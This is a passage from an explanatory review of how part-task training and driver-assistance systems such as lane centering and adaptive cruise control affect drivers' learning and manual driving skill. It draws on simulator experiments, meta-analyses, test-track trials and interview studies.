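Many of the early experiments used tracking tasks, as the Delft experiment did. In 1962 George Briggs and James Naylor trained male undergraduates to track in three dimensions at once. Some practiced first with a control that responded simply, then moved to one that responded in a more complicated way. According to Goettl and Shute's summary, the simplified practice transferred, but by less than 100%.

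Naylor and Briggs went on to propose a rule for when to divide a task, based on its complexity (how demanding each part is on its own) and its organization (how strongly the parts depend on each other). Greater complexity favors practicing the parts separately when they are largely independent, but practicing the whole task when they are closely linked. Under this rule, difficulty alone is a poor reason to divide a task.

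In *Part-Task Training Strategies in Simulated Carrier Landing Final Approach Training*, Wightman (1983) tested segmentation and simplification on a very difficult steering task. Forty male undergraduates learned to land a simulated Navy jet on an aircraft carrier. They had to stay on the glideslope, the correct descent path, using a deck light that showed whether they were too high or too low. They also had to stay lined up with the deck and hold the aircraft at the right angle to the airflow.

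Each student made 48 training landings. Half always started 6,000 feet out. The others made 16 landings from 2,000 feet out, then 16 from 4,000 feet and 16 from 6,000 feet. Instructors gave feedback after each landing. The next day, every student except one who was ill flew the full approach.

The students who had trained in segments flew the approach better, even though they had flown a third less distance in training. Their average glideslope error was 0.55 degrees, compared with 0.70 for those who had practiced the whole approach. Over the last 1,000 feet, where small errors matter most, their average error was 0.92 degrees, compared with 1.33.

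Wightman had also tested the students' coordination with an Atari air-combat game. By the last test landing he analyzed, the better players who had trained on the whole approach had caught up with those who had trained in segments, and both groups had an error of 0.64 degrees over the last 1,000 feet. The weaker players who had trained on the whole approach still had an error of 1.98 degrees, about twice that of weaker players who had trained in segments.

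There are two likely reasons why segments helped. A student who starts close to the ship and on the correct path can tell that any error comes from something he just did, while a student who starts far out is still correcting earlier mistakes when he reaches the hardest stretch. On a short approach, the student also sees the result of the landing sooner after the actions that produced it. Wightman could not separate these explanations, because the hardest part of a carrier landing is also the last part.

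Wightman's attempt to simplify the task failed. The jet responds sluggishly to the throttle, so half the students in each group trained first in a lighter aircraft that reacted faster. He loaded it with 225 pounds of fuel for the first 16 landings, 2,225 for the next 16 and 4,225 for the rest, and told the students before each change. This gave the better game players no significant advantage and hurt the weaker ones, whose error over the last 1,000 feet was 1.67 degrees, compared with 0.97 for weaker players who had always flown the heavy aircraft.

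Wightman's explanation is that the students had to change their responses while the view from the cockpit stayed the same. This is relevant to assistance that acts through the steering wheel, because the road looks the same whether or not a motor is adding torque. A driver who has adapted his steering to the assisted car gets little visual warning that he has to steer differently when the assistance is off.

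The experiment was limited because training and testing were both in the simulator, and the students were complete beginners with no intention of flying. But Goettl and Shute cite other experiments in which practicing segments worked better than practicing the whole task, including one on an air-to-ground attack and one on learning a sequence of notes on a keyboard.

### Space Fortress

Fractionation has had its best results in Space Fortress, a video game that psychologists built to study how people learn complex skills. The player flies a ship around a fortress and tries to destroy the fortress with missiles. The ship keeps moving in one direction until the player turns it and applies thrust, which beginners find unintuitive. Meanwhile, the fortress fires back and mines chase the ship. The player has to identify some mines by a letter before shooting them, and has a limited supply of missiles.

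Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues (1989), in *The Training of Complex Task Performance*, compared three ways of teaching the game to 33 people. One group spent part of its training on a series of subtasks chosen to build a good strategy. Another always played the whole game, but instructions and feedback directed attention to one component at a time. A control group simply played. The subtask group finished with the highest scores and the control group with the lowest. But when the players had to do a second task at the same time, the group trained on the whole game with shifting emphasis held up best.

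That last result matters for driving because drivers rarely do only one thing at a time. It suggests that people can learn the parts of a task well separately and still be less able to handle them under pressure.

Roessingh and colleagues used the same game to ask how long part practice should last. They assumed that a player's speed at destroying fortresses rises in a straight line with practice, and that each hour on a part makes the player learn the whole game faster. With T hours of training in total and p of them spent on the part, the final speed is

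R = h + (a + bp)(T − p)

where h is a fixed head start from part practice, a is how fast the player would improve without it, and b is how much each hour of it adds to that rate. More part practice raises the first bracket but leaves less time to use the benefit, which shrinks the second. The best compromise is

p = ½ (T − a/b)

The ratio a/b is the amount of part practice that would double the player's rate of improvement. If the ratio is 4 hours and the course lasts 16, the player should spend 6 hours on the part. If the ratio is 16 hours or more, she should skip part practice. Under these assumptions, she should never spend more than half the course on the part.

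The supporting experiment was small, with twelve male students practicing for 16 hours each. Of the six who started with part of the game, two switched to the whole game after 100 minutes, two after 200 minutes and two after 10 hours. Learning also slows with practice rather than following a straight line. Still, the formula illustrates a problem with using assistance as training, because p equals T for a driver who never switches it off.

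Space Fortress may also make fractionation look more effective than it usually is, because researchers had analyzed the game carefully before choosing which parts to train. Wightman and Lintern concluded that fractionation beats whole-task practice only when the trainer divides the task systematically, and Goettl and Shute found that the choice of parts matters a great deal. In their first experiment, on a desktop flight simulator, people who practiced a set of component tasks improved at the whole task, but less than people who had practiced the whole task. Goettl and Shute then tested the whole-task group on the components to see which skills it had picked up. A new group that practiced only the components for those skills did as well as a whole-task group. Carmakers choose what to automate for other reasons, such as comfort and what their sensors can handle, so any match between the tasks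 left to the driver and the skills the driver most needs to practice is largely luck.

### The pooled results

Wickens, Hutchins and colleagues (2013) combined 37 transfer studies in *Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies*. Plott and colleagues report the results as transfer ratios and as Hedges' g. The transfer ratio is the trained group's performance on the whole task divided by the control group's, so 0.87 means 13% worse. It is different from the transfer effectiveness ratio, which measures hours saved. Hedges' g is an effect size in standard deviations, and a negative value means the training method did worse.

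| Training method | Transfer ratio | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Part-task training, all kinds | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Part-task training where the whole task combines the parts at the same time | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Whole task with shifting emphasis | 1.27 | +0.74 |
| Whole task with increasing difficulty | 1.22 | +0.03 |

Fractionation was clearly worse than practicing the whole task. Segmentation made no difference on average, which is less favorable than Wightman's result but does not refute it. Shifting emphasis, the method that helped Space Fortress players cope with a second task, worked best.

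The two measures give different results for increasing difficulty, which is a form of simplification, and the average combines schedules with very different effects. When the trainer raised the difficulty in fixed steps, people did 23% worse than those who practiced without such steps. When the difficulty rose in response to each trainee's performance, they did 36% better than on a fixed schedule. The benefit of increasing difficulty appeared mainly in immediate tests, and the transfer ratio fell from 1.39 to 0.95 in delayed tests.

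These figures are rougher than they look because many studies contributed several results, which the analysis counted as independent. Wickens and colleagues also concentrated more on cognitive skills than on physical control. So the averages are better evidence of how the methods rank than of how much worse a driver would steer after a month with cruise control.

### Why some parts have to be learned together

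Fractionation gives a trainee no practice in sharing attention between parts of a task. Someone who has practiced steering and braking separately still has to learn when to shift attention from one to the other once she starts on the whole task.

With some practice on the whole task, she may pick it up quickly. In *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013) taught 39 people to drive a small ground vehicle by remote control while spotting other vehicles and identifying them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Everyone trained in a simulator, some on the separate parts, some on the whole task and some on both. A week later they did the whole task with the real vehicle. One group had practiced the parts in the simulator and then again on the real vehicle before the test. That group had fewer collisions, needed fewer runs to reach the required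 standard, and spent 46% less time on the real vehicle than the others.

It also had an extra round of practice, although McDermott and colleagues judge from the learning curves that this does not explain the whole advantage. The other groups, including one that had practiced only parts in the simulator, did about equally well. So people can learn some simultaneous tasks separately with little loss in performance.

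In that experiment, steering the vehicle did not change what an enemy truck looked like, and identifying the truck did not change how the vehicle steered. Fractionation causes more trouble when the right action in one part depends on what is happening in the other. The trainee then learns a response that is correct only while the other part stays as it was in practice, and she may become fluent at it and have to unlearn it later. Paying more attention to the isolated part would not reveal the problem, so the spare capacity that assistance provides cannot fix it.

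Segmentation mostly avoids this. A bad start makes parking harder to finish, but one stage of a task affects the next only at the point where the first ends and the second begins. So the trainer can set up a good starting position and let the learner practice from there.

### Steering depends on speed

Steering and speed control are closely linked whenever the road bends. A car going around a bend accelerates sideways, toward the inside of the curve, by

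a = v² / r

where v is its speed and r is the radius of the bend. On a bend with a radius of 100 meters, a car at 15 meters per second (54 km/h) has a sideways acceleration of 2.25 m/s². At 20 meters per second (72 km/h), it is 4 m/s². The driver has gone a third faster, and the tires have to supply 78% more sideways force. On a wet road that may be a large share of all the grip they have.

Small steering errors also grow faster. A car pointed one degree off the direction of the lane drifts sideways about 26 centimeters per second at the lower speed and 35 at the higher one. The same movement of the steering wheel also has a stronger effect, so a driver has to learn how much and how soon to steer at each speed.

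The most useful thing a learner can discover is that slowing down before a bend makes it easier. If her speed is automated, she never learns this through her own actions. She may feel that some bends are harder than others, but she gets no practice in seeing a tight bend ahead, judging a speed for it and finding out whether she judged well. Some newer systems slow down for bends on their own, which makes the drive safer but gives her even less reason to notice that the speed had to be chosen.

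When a driver uses lane centering but works the pedals herself, she chooses the speed and the system steers. She could form the habit of entering bends at a speed that the system can steer through but she can't.

The link between speed and steering is much weaker on a motorway. On a curve with a radius of 1,000 meters, going from 25 to 30 meters per second (90 to 108 km/h) raises the sideways acceleration from about 0.6 to 0.9 m/s², which hardly changes how the driver has to steer. Holding a gap to the car ahead and staying in a wide, nearly straight lane are nearly independent, like driving the remote vehicle and spotting trucks. By Naylor and Briggs's rule, adaptive cruise control should therefore do little harm to someone learning to steer on a motorway, and it may help if she is overloaded. Problems arise when she uses it on winding roads, or when she learns mostly on motorways and assumes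 she can steer anywhere.

Partial automation leaves the driver no control task to learn, because the car handles both steering and speed. According to cognitive load theory, she might at best use the spare mental capacity to get better at reading traffic. As with the airline pilots, that depends on whether she follows what is happening.

### Fitting the assistance to the driver

Takahiro Wada, then an engineer at Ritsumeikan University in Japan, wrote a paper asking whether a car could reduce drivers' workload and develop their skill at the same time. He matched types of assistance to training methods and suggested how designers could adjust the difficulty in each.

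| Training method | What the assistance does | Example | How to adjust the difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractionation | Takes one of two simultaneous tasks | The car controls speed while the driver steers | Leave the driver the task she needs to learn, if it is within her reach |
| Segmentation | Takes one stage, such as deciding or acting | The car helps choose a gap and the driver merges into it | The same |
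| Simplification | Helps only when the driver is in difficulty, or makes the traffic situation easier | The car recommends a speed that makes merging simpler | Change the point at which help begins |
| Guidance | Pushes or prompts the driver toward the right action | Torque on the wheel, or a sound that tells the driver when to turn it while reversing | Change the strength of the push |

The mapping is useful because it separates systems that a driver might regard as the same kind of help. But Wada stretches the term segmentation to cover mental stages, such as deciding and then acting, which often overlap. The segments in the carrier experiment were consecutive parts of one approach. Wada attributes the difficulty of merging to choosing a gap while controlling the speed. Separating those two jobs looks more like fractionation, so a system that picks the gap may build less skill than the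 neutral average result for segmentation suggests.

Guidance is the form of assistance that leaves most of the task to the driver, who still steers and works the pedals. The closest pooled evidence in Plott and colleagues' report concerns methods that prevent errors early in training. These "training wheels" methods, such as blocking certain options in a computer program or supplying worked examples, had a transfer ratio of 1.30. The ratio was 1.56 for tasks close to the training and 0.91 for more complex ones. Fading, in which trainers remove support step by step, had a ratio of 1.58, although only eight studies tested it. Using a computer program is very different from driving, but the results suggest that guidance could teach people a maneuver without preparing them for harder versions of it.

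Wada's main condition is that the designer fit the difficulty of the task to the individual driver. The car should help with what she cannot yet do and leave her what she does badly but can manage with reasonable effort. She has nothing to work at if the task is too easy, and if it is too hard she is overloaded and fails too often to learn from it. In between, she gets a mix of success and failure that shows her what to change, and succeeding at something challenging keeps her motivated. The pooled results support this part of his argument, since increasing difficulty worked when it followed the trainee's performance and failed when it followed a timetable.

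In rehabilitation, some robots push a patient's arm further off target so that the patient has to correct a larger error, and this appears to help people who are already fairly skilled. Wada rules this out for cars, because the driver is learning in real traffic and nobody would accept an assistance system that made driving harder. The assistance therefore has to make driving easier while leaving it difficult enough for the driver to learn.

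Such a level may not exist for every driver and every task. Stronger guidance normally makes the task easier, but it makes the task harder when the driver intends to take a different path from the system's, because she has to steer against it. Wada's test was a small parking experiment in which participants had agreed to follow the wheel, so this conflict hardly arose.

Parking may be the best place to try his approach. It has stages, happens at walking pace, and is hard enough that many drivers would benefit from help. It also seems to be the skill drivers are most likely to lose if the car does it for them. Torque that guides a driver's hands through the maneuver and weakens as she improves could teach her to park. If the system turns the wheel by itself, she has little to learn from except watching.

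Wada acknowledges that there is no systematic method for setting the difficulty, and that designers mostly rely on task analysis and trial and error. The car would also need to measure how well its driver copes without help. Ordinary adaptive cruise control doesn't measure this, and gives a new driver the same assistance as one with thirty years of experience.

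## Do people drive worse just after assistance is switched off?

People often drive slightly worse just after assistance is switched off, though probably not for long. In several experiments, people who had just had help with steering or with following another car weaved more or followed more closely once they were driving by hand again. This carry-over effect matters for safety, since a driver may have to take over on a difficult stretch of road. But it is weak evidence about lasting skill, because the participants already knew how to drive and used the assistance for between a few minutes and an hour and a half.

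### Eighty minutes of lane centering

Miller ran the most thorough of these experiments. Each person completed eight drives. The 30 people in the lane centering group had the system on in drives 3 to 6, for about 80 minutes in all, and the 18 in the manual group never had it. In drives 2 to 7, everyone did tasks on a touchscreen beside the steering wheel. They looked up contacts, picked songs, tuned the radio, adjusted the heating and dialed phone numbers that a recorded voice gave partly as words. They worked at their own pace, and a new task came up ten seconds after they finished the last one.

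Drives 1 and 8 had no touchscreen tasks, so it makes sense to compare drive 8 with drive 1, and drive 7 with drive 2. The figures below are changes for each group, calculated from the coefficients in Miller's statistical models. The buzzes came from the motor on the driver's neck and were used to measure workload.

| Measure | Drives compared | Lane centering group | Manual group |
|---|---|---|---|
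| Weaving (SDLP) | 2 and 7, with touchscreen | +16% | −9% |
| Weaving (SDLP) | 1 and 8, without touchscreen | +4% | −13% |
| Time to collision | 2 and 7, with touchscreen | −43% | −11% |
| Time to collision | 1 and 8, without touchscreen | −25% | −11% |
| Time to respond to a buzz | 2 and 7, with touchscreen | −78 ms | −125 ms |
| Missed buzzes | 2 and 7, with touchscreen | −33% | −47% |

The first row is the clearest sign that lane keeping got worse. The lane centering group's average SDLP rose from 17.1 inches (43 cm) in drive 2 to 20.4 inches (52 cm) in drive 7. A perfectly centered car had about 94 cm to spare on each side, so the difference is not trivial. Surprise can't explain it, because Miller told the drivers before each drive whether the system would be on, and they had a ten-minute break first. A sudden handover might have produced a larger effect.

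Miller overstates the increase by suggesting that three extra inches over a 90-second stretch of road could add up to five feet over half an hour. SDLP measures how much a car weaves, so it doesn't accumulate with time. A car that weaves three inches more at the start of a journey may still weave only three inches more at the end.

Miller reports that workload rose when the system was switched off, since drivers took about 55 milliseconds longer to respond to a buzz than in their last assisted drive. But they were still 78 milliseconds faster than in drive 2, before they had used the system. Manual driving had become easier for them, though less so than for the people who had driven manually throughout.

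By drive 8, most of the worsening had gone. The lane centering group weaved only 4% more than in its first drive. After adjusting for starting levels, it still did about 20% worse than the manual group, compared with 28% worse in drive 7. The remaining gap was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) and came mainly from the manual group's improvement. This looks more like the lane centering group missed a chance to get used to this simulator and road than like it lost a skill.

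Drive 8 doesn't prove that their steering had recovered, though. The touchscreen tasks ended at the same time, so the drivers may have steered better simply because they had nothing else to do.

### Where the extra weaving came from

Drivers took on more touchscreen tasks with lane centering on. The average driver completed about 26 in drive 2. By drive 6, that number had risen by about six more in the lane centering group than in the manual group. In drive 7, with the system off, both groups' gains since drive 2 were about the same, but the way the lane centering group looked at the screen had changed.

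| Glances at the touchscreen | Lane centering group, drive 2 | Lane centering group, drive 7 | Manual group, drive 2 | Manual group, drive 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 1.54 s | 1.90 s | 1.50 s | 1.50 s |
| Length that one glance in ten exceeded | 2.4 s | 3.0 s | 2.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Share longer than two seconds | 22% | 36% | 19% | 19% |

At 50 mph, a car covers about 67 meters in three seconds. Both groups spent less total time looking at the screen per task than before, but the lane centering group had learned to do the tasks in fewer, longer glances. That is fairly safe while the car steers itself, but the drivers kept doing it after lane centering was switched off.

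A car drifts while its driver looks away, and the driver corrects the drift after looking back. Longer glances away could therefore make a car weave more even if the driver steers as well as ever when watching the road. Miller cites earlier research that links time with eyes off the road to a higher SDLP, but did not test whether the drivers whose glances lengthened most also weaved more.

The lane centering group also had less practice at steering by hand while using the touchscreen. Excluding short practice runs, drive 7 was only their second time doing both at once, compared with the manual group's sixth. This is the usual weakness of fractionation. Miller acknowledges that the results may partly reflect people learning to share their time between the tasks. Having less practice would explain why the lane centering group didn't improve but not why it did worse than in drive 2, while the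 longer glances could explain both.

On the uphill bends, many participants cut the corner by driving over the center line, perhaps because nothing was coming the other way. This raises SDLP just as a clumsy correction does, so some of the weaving may not have been poor steering.

Miller also looked at whether the effect depended on trust. At the end of each day, the drivers who had used the system answered eight questions about it, and Miller used their answers to sort them into groups with low (six people), medium (11) and high trust (13). According to the thesis's abstract, the most trusting drivers had the largest declines in performance. The steering results are weak evidence for this. All three groups weaved more in drive 7, and the differences in how much their weaving increased could easily be due to chance (p = 0.75).

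Trust was more closely related to where people looked. The middle-trust group's trust had grown most over the three days, and its glances also lengthened most, from an average of 1.51 to 2.03 seconds. The high-trust drivers already took the longest glances in drive 2, before they had used the system, so the link between trust and looking away is partly due to the kind of driver who trusts such a system. None of the six low-trust drivers had committed a moving violation in the past five years, compared with 13 of the other 24.

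### Following distance

Drivers who had used lane centering ended up with a much smaller safety margin behind the car ahead. A lack of practice with the pedals can't explain this fall in time to collision, because the system only steered and drivers in both groups worked the pedals themselves in all eight drives.

The lane centering group seems to have changed how much room they thought they needed. When the touchscreen tasks began in drive 2, both groups left a larger margin, and time to collision rose by about three-quarters. The lane centering group gave up that extra margin once the car was steering. In drive 7 they had to steer and use the touchscreen again, but their time to collision stayed about the same as in drive 1, when they had no touchscreen tasks.

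A system that controls the gap to the car ahead can change drivers' habits more directly. Miller cites a 2014 German simulator experiment in which 19 people followed a car manually for 12 km, spent 33 km in an automated convoy, and then drove manually for another 12 km. In the convoy, their car stayed just 0.3 seconds behind the one in front, or about 8 meters at 100 km/h. More than half of the participants found this highly uncomfortable. Even so, the group's average gap when driving manually fell from 2.7 seconds before the convoy to 2.1 seconds after it, and a few people followed at half a second. The effect wore off within about 10 km, or six minutes.

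The convoy drivers in the same experiment also weaved more afterward, with SDLP rising from 18 to 22 cm. The likely cause was the long, monotonous drive rather than a loss of steering skill, because a control group of 22 people who drove manually the whole way showed a similar increase. The control group's headway did not fall, which suggests that the convoy did cause the closer following. The comparison isn't perfect, since the researchers added the control group later and at a different university.

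Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020), in *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, tested whether drivers copy the gap that a system keeps. They recruited 32 people to drive on a simulated urban road at up to 40 mph, and analyzed data from 28. Each person first drove manually. The car then drove itself for four periods of about five minutes each, staying 1.5 seconds behind another car in two of them and 0.5 seconds behind in the other two. After each period, the person drove manually for about five minutes.

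Average headway fell from 3.78 seconds in the baseline manual drive to 2.7 seconds in the later manual drives. Much of this drop may have nothing to do with automation. Everyone did the baseline drive first, and no group drove manually throughout. The baseline headway was also unusually long, since drivers typically follow at 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The participants may have been cautious at first in an unfamiliar simulator and then relaxed.

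The comparison between the two gaps is more convincing, because every driver experienced both and the researchers varied the order. Headway fell by 1.25 seconds after the short gap and by 0.9 seconds after the long one. The system's two gaps differed by one second, and the gaps drivers chose for themselves afterward differed by about a third of that (0.35 seconds, or about 6 meters at 40 mph). Drivers followed more closely after the short gap even though most of them thought it was unsafe.

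Headway also fell more if the car in front was still there when the driver took over (1.23 seconds) than if it had turned off and another appeared a little later (0.92 seconds). It made no detectable difference whether people had watched the road or played a game on a center-console screen during the automated periods.

Louw and colleagues also measured how much each driver's headway varied, and found no change after automation. If the drivers had become worse at using the pedals, their headway should have varied more. They seem to have controlled the gap as well as before, but kept it shorter.

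Whether ordinary adaptive cruise control has this effect is less clear. Louw and colleagues cite research in which drivers followed more closely and drove faster after using it. They also cite a study that found no change in either, and another in which experienced users left longer gaps and drove more slowly. Few cars on the road follow at a gap of half a second, let alone 0.3 seconds, so the two experiments that used those gaps probably show the effect near its largest.

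### Emergencies

Braking late for a deer is more likely to cause a crash than weaving slightly more on an empty road. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* (2022) reports an experiment on reactions to sudden hazards, with a more optimistic conclusion. Forty-eight people drove an 18.5-mile simulated loop four times over about two weeks. Four equal groups drove with lane keeping, with a form of adaptive cruise control that kept a half-second gap to the car ahead, with both, or with neither. In the first and last sessions, either a deer ran across the road or a barrel rolled off a truck.

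Drivers using assistance might respond badly to an emergency because they have gradually come to rely on it too much, or because they don't yet understand a new system. The researchers wanted to distinguish these explanations. Crashes should become more common with experience under the first and less common under the second.

| Group | Crashed in first session | Crashed in last session |
|---|---|---|
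| No assistance | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Lane keeping | 9 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Cruise control | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Both | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The changes were not statistically significant, and the Federal Highway Administration concluded that growing used to assistance had not impaired people's responses to emergencies.

This doesn't contradict Miller's results. The assistance stayed available during the emergencies, so the experiment did not measure how well people drove without it. The lane keeping group had also done nearly all of its own steering, because its system only vibrated the seat when the car came near the edge of the lane and steered gently back if the car crossed the line.

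The emergencies were also so hard that they couldn't separate good drivers from bad ones. People crashed in 80 of the 96 events, at an average of about 39 mph, so most had barely slowed down. With only 12 people per group and so many crashes, the experiment could have missed a considerable decline. The lane keeping group was less likely to brake than the others, which the researchers could not explain. This was true in both the first and last sessions, so it probably did not come from drivers gradually adapting to the system.

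The drivers' eye movements are more informative. From the second session on, drivers with cruise control tended to spend more of their time looking at the road ahead than drivers without it, apparently because they no longer had to check their speed. Miller's drivers used their spare attention on a touchscreen, which these drivers didn't have. Whether assistance makes drivers more or less attentive may depend a lot on what else there is to do in the car.

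In a 2025 experiment at Macquarie University, participants covered about 6 km in a simulator. When the car was driving itself, they traveled further before reacting to hazards, both those they could anticipate, such as a car with its turn signal on, and surprises, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. They also rated their own awareness of the situation more highly than people driving manually did. These results show inattention during automation but, like the deer and barrel examples, don't show how well the same people would drive afterward.

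### A real car on a test track

Most simulators don't reproduce the forces a driver feels when a car turns or brakes, and Miller's did not move at all. People may therefore find it harder to resume steering in a simulator than in a car. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, tried a similar experiment with a real Volvo on a test track near Gothenburg. A driver in the back seat secretly steered with a second steering wheel, so that the car seemed to drive itself. Meanwhile, the 17 participants played a game on a tablet, which driver assistance doesn't allow.

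After either 4.5 or 14 minutes, the system asked the drivers to take over. The car they had been following then changed lanes to reveal traffic cones, like those around road works, that they had to steer through at 60 to 70 km/h. They had about ten seconds between the request and the first cone.

Everyone took over well before the cones, and nobody crashed. Compared with an earlier manual run, drivers began steering at about the same time or sooner, whether the automated period had been short or long, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated slightly harder. Pipkorn and colleagues conclude that the aftereffects were smaller than in earlier simulator studies, but they don't know whether this was because of the real car or the generous warning. In many of the simulator studies, drivers had come upon a broken-down car at over 100 km/h soon after taking over.

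Familiarity probably helped too. The participants were Volvo employees, though not test drivers, and they had already driven through the cones twice before their first automated period. That practice could have hidden a small loss of precision. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a study on public roads in which all the drivers had stabilized their driving within five seconds of taking over. If that is typical, most of the difficulty passes quickly when the road ahead is easy.

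### Could 80 minutes erode a skill?

Miller suggests that changes like those in the lane centering group may reflect improper reliance on the system or lead to "skill atrophy" (deskilling). The results fit reliance well but not atrophy.

Skills atrophy when people stop using them, and these drivers had not stopped. Twenty-one of the 30 normally drove every day, and the experiment took place within a week. Most of the drivers probably spent more time that week steering their own cars than letting the simulator steer for them.

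The decline was also much too fast to be a loss of skill from lack of practice. From drive 2 to drive 7, the lane centering group's average SDLP rose by about 0.6 standard deviations. In the large 2025 meta-analysis of procedural skills, accuracy fell by a further 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice. At that rate, a decline this large would take roughly eight months without any driving. The comparison is crude, because the two standard deviations don't measure quite the same thing, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for 80 minutes to be enough. Even the novices in the Delft tracking experiment kept most of their skill for months.

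Miller's main explanation is malleable attentional resources, the theory that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them, leaving them unprepared when the demands return. This may happen on a dull motorway, but it fits the experiment poorly. The drivers filled the time with touchscreen tasks, and in the first three assisted drives their workload was not significantly lower than the manual group's trend would predict. In the fourth, it was clearly lower on only one of the two measures. If the drivers were busy most of the time, it is hard to see why their capacity would have shrunk.

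A simpler possibility is that the drivers had to get used to the steering wheel again. With lane centering on, the car stayed in the lane whether they rested their hands on the wheel or took them off. In drive 7, the road looked the same, but every movement of the wheel affected the car's path. The students in Wightman's carrier experiment had a similar problem when the aircraft's response changed while the view from the cockpit stayed the same.

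This kind of readjustment should take minutes, so the weaving should be worst at the start of drive 7 and then decline. Miller divided each drive into 11 stretches of road and could have checked for this decline, but the thesis averages the results by road type and doesn't report how steering changed during the drive.

Habits explain more of the evidence than lost ability does. Miller's drivers kept looking away for as long as they had when the car was steering, and the convoy and Leeds drivers partly kept to the short gap they had become used to with the system on. Two possible reasons for the short gap, neither of which requires a loss of skill, are that nothing bad had happened at that distance, or that a two-second gap looks large after 20 minutes of following a vehicle 8 meters ahead.

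Habits can still cause crashes, and they may strengthen with use. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier four-week trial on real roads. In the second part of the trial, drivers were more likely to look at or handle something unrelated to driving when partial automation was on than when they drove manually.

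### What a later test would show

Miller could have tested these explanations by bringing both groups back a month later for two manual drives, one without the touchscreen and one with it. The explanations predict different results for the lane centering group.

| Explanation | Later drive without touchscreen | Later drive with touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost steering skill | Weaves more than in drive 1 | Weaves more than in drive 2 |
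| Habit of long glances | Back to normal | Weaves more than in drive 2, if the habit has lasted |
| Too little practice at steering and using the touchscreen together | Back to normal | No worse than in drive 2, but worse than the manual group |
| Readjusting to the steering wheel | Back to normal | Back to normal |

The researchers would need to record how much everyone drove in the meantime and account for the manual group's extra 80 minutes of steering in the simulator. They could account for the extra steering by giving the lane centering group four more manual drives at the end to see whether it catches up. If it catches up faster than the manual group originally learned, its drivers had probably kept more skill than their first scores suggested, like the Delft participants who recovered within a few runs.

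Based on drive 8, the first later drive would probably show little or no decline. That would answer the question only for 80 minutes of lane centering, which someone using it on a motorway commute could reach within two or three days.

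## What happens over months and years of everyday use?

Nobody yet knows how months or years of assistance affect manual skill. No published study appears to have tested drivers' unassisted driving before and after long-term everyday use, or compared long-term users with similar drivers who have never had the systems. The evidence from outside the simulator comes mainly from drivers' self-reports and from cameras in cars on ordinary roads. It shows a good deal about habits and attention but very little about how well people drive with the assistance off.

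### What drivers say they have lost

Some drivers think their skills have declined, mostly at parking. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, analyzed hour-long telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78. The questions covered trust, changes in how people used the systems, and the systems' advantages and disadvantages. None of the main ones were about driving skill, so the people who mentioned losing it were probably not just agreeing with a suggestion.

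Loss of driving skill was one of four themes in the analysis, along with greater tolerance of risk, less engagement in driving, and changing responses to warnings. The paper refers to "several" or "many" participants and never gives a count, so readers can't tell how common the loss was. It lists braking, steering and parking among the affected skills, but its quoted examples of lost skill are all about parking. Of the four people quoted under this theme, one gave an opinion about new drivers and another said his or her wife had struggled to reverse into a space in a loaner car without a camera. The other two seem to have been speaking from their own experience, including one who said, "I can't imagine parking without the rear-view camera."

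Rear-view cameras and parking sensors don't steer or brake, so these drivers still got plenty of practice at moving the car into a space. But they had stopped practicing judging the distance with mirrors and a look over the shoulder. They may have become quite good at parking with a screen, then found that the skill transferred poorly to a car without one. Automatic parallel parking, which takes away much more of the practice, was one of the systems that qualified people for the study, but none of the quoted comments mention it.

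Other comments describe habits that drivers carried into cars without the equipment. One person had become so used to blind-spot warnings that, in a car without them, the lack of a signal seemed to mean that no vehicle was there. Another forgot that a son's car had no sensors and nearly reversed it into a pole. The drivers presumably still knew how to check a blind spot, so these potentially dangerous mistakes resemble the long glances in Miller's simulator more than a loss of vehicle control.

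A borrowed car is also an imperfect test, because it may be longer than the driver's own car or have a smaller rear window. Either difference would make parking harder even for someone who had never used a camera.

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or exaggerated, and that only one researcher coded the interviews. The study also offers little evidence about very long use, because nearly three-quarters of the participants had driven their current car for less than two years, and some had barely used its systems.

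The interviews can't rule out a decline in steering and anticipation, because drivers can't report a decline they haven't noticed. A driver who can't get into a parking space realizes it at once, but one who has become half a second slower to notice brake lights two cars ahead may never find out.

The paper goes beyond its evidence in suggesting that drivers who rely on adaptive cruise control eventually lose the skill needed to keep a safe distance. Its participants described choosing to drive faster or closer to the car ahead with the system on. One normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set the cruise control at the limit. This change in driving style doesn't show that the driver could no longer judge a gap.

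### Drivers who had stopped driving

*Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving*, from an earlier European project, reports that an online study showed "a dominance of initial skilling over de-skilling effects." The study did not compare people who used assistance with people who didn't, so this result doesn't show that assistance builds more skill than it erodes.

SECAN-Lab, a research group at the University of Luxembourg, planned a questionnaire to compare experienced drivers with people who had started driving again after a long break (*Driver Questionniares*). The break was a stand-in for time spent using automated driving. The group adapted two established questionnaires, one about driving behavior and one about driving skills, hoping to learn which skills disappear and how soon. Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues (2016) published the project's work on skilling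 and deskilling in *You Never Forget How to Drive*, whose title reflects the general conclusion.

"Initial skilling" most likely means the skill people gained while learning to drive and in their early years on the road. If so, drivers' ratings of their own ability depended more on how much they had originally learned than on how much they had lost during the break. This fits the research on overlearning and adds to the concern about people who learn to drive with assistance.

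The survey was a harsh test in one respect, because people who stop driving get no practice at all. If a complete break does little damage, partial assistance should do less. But the survey measured what people thought of their own driving, and someone who has been away for years may not be a good judge. It also could not include people who tried driving again, found it too difficult and gave up, and leaving them out would make the effect of a break look smaller.

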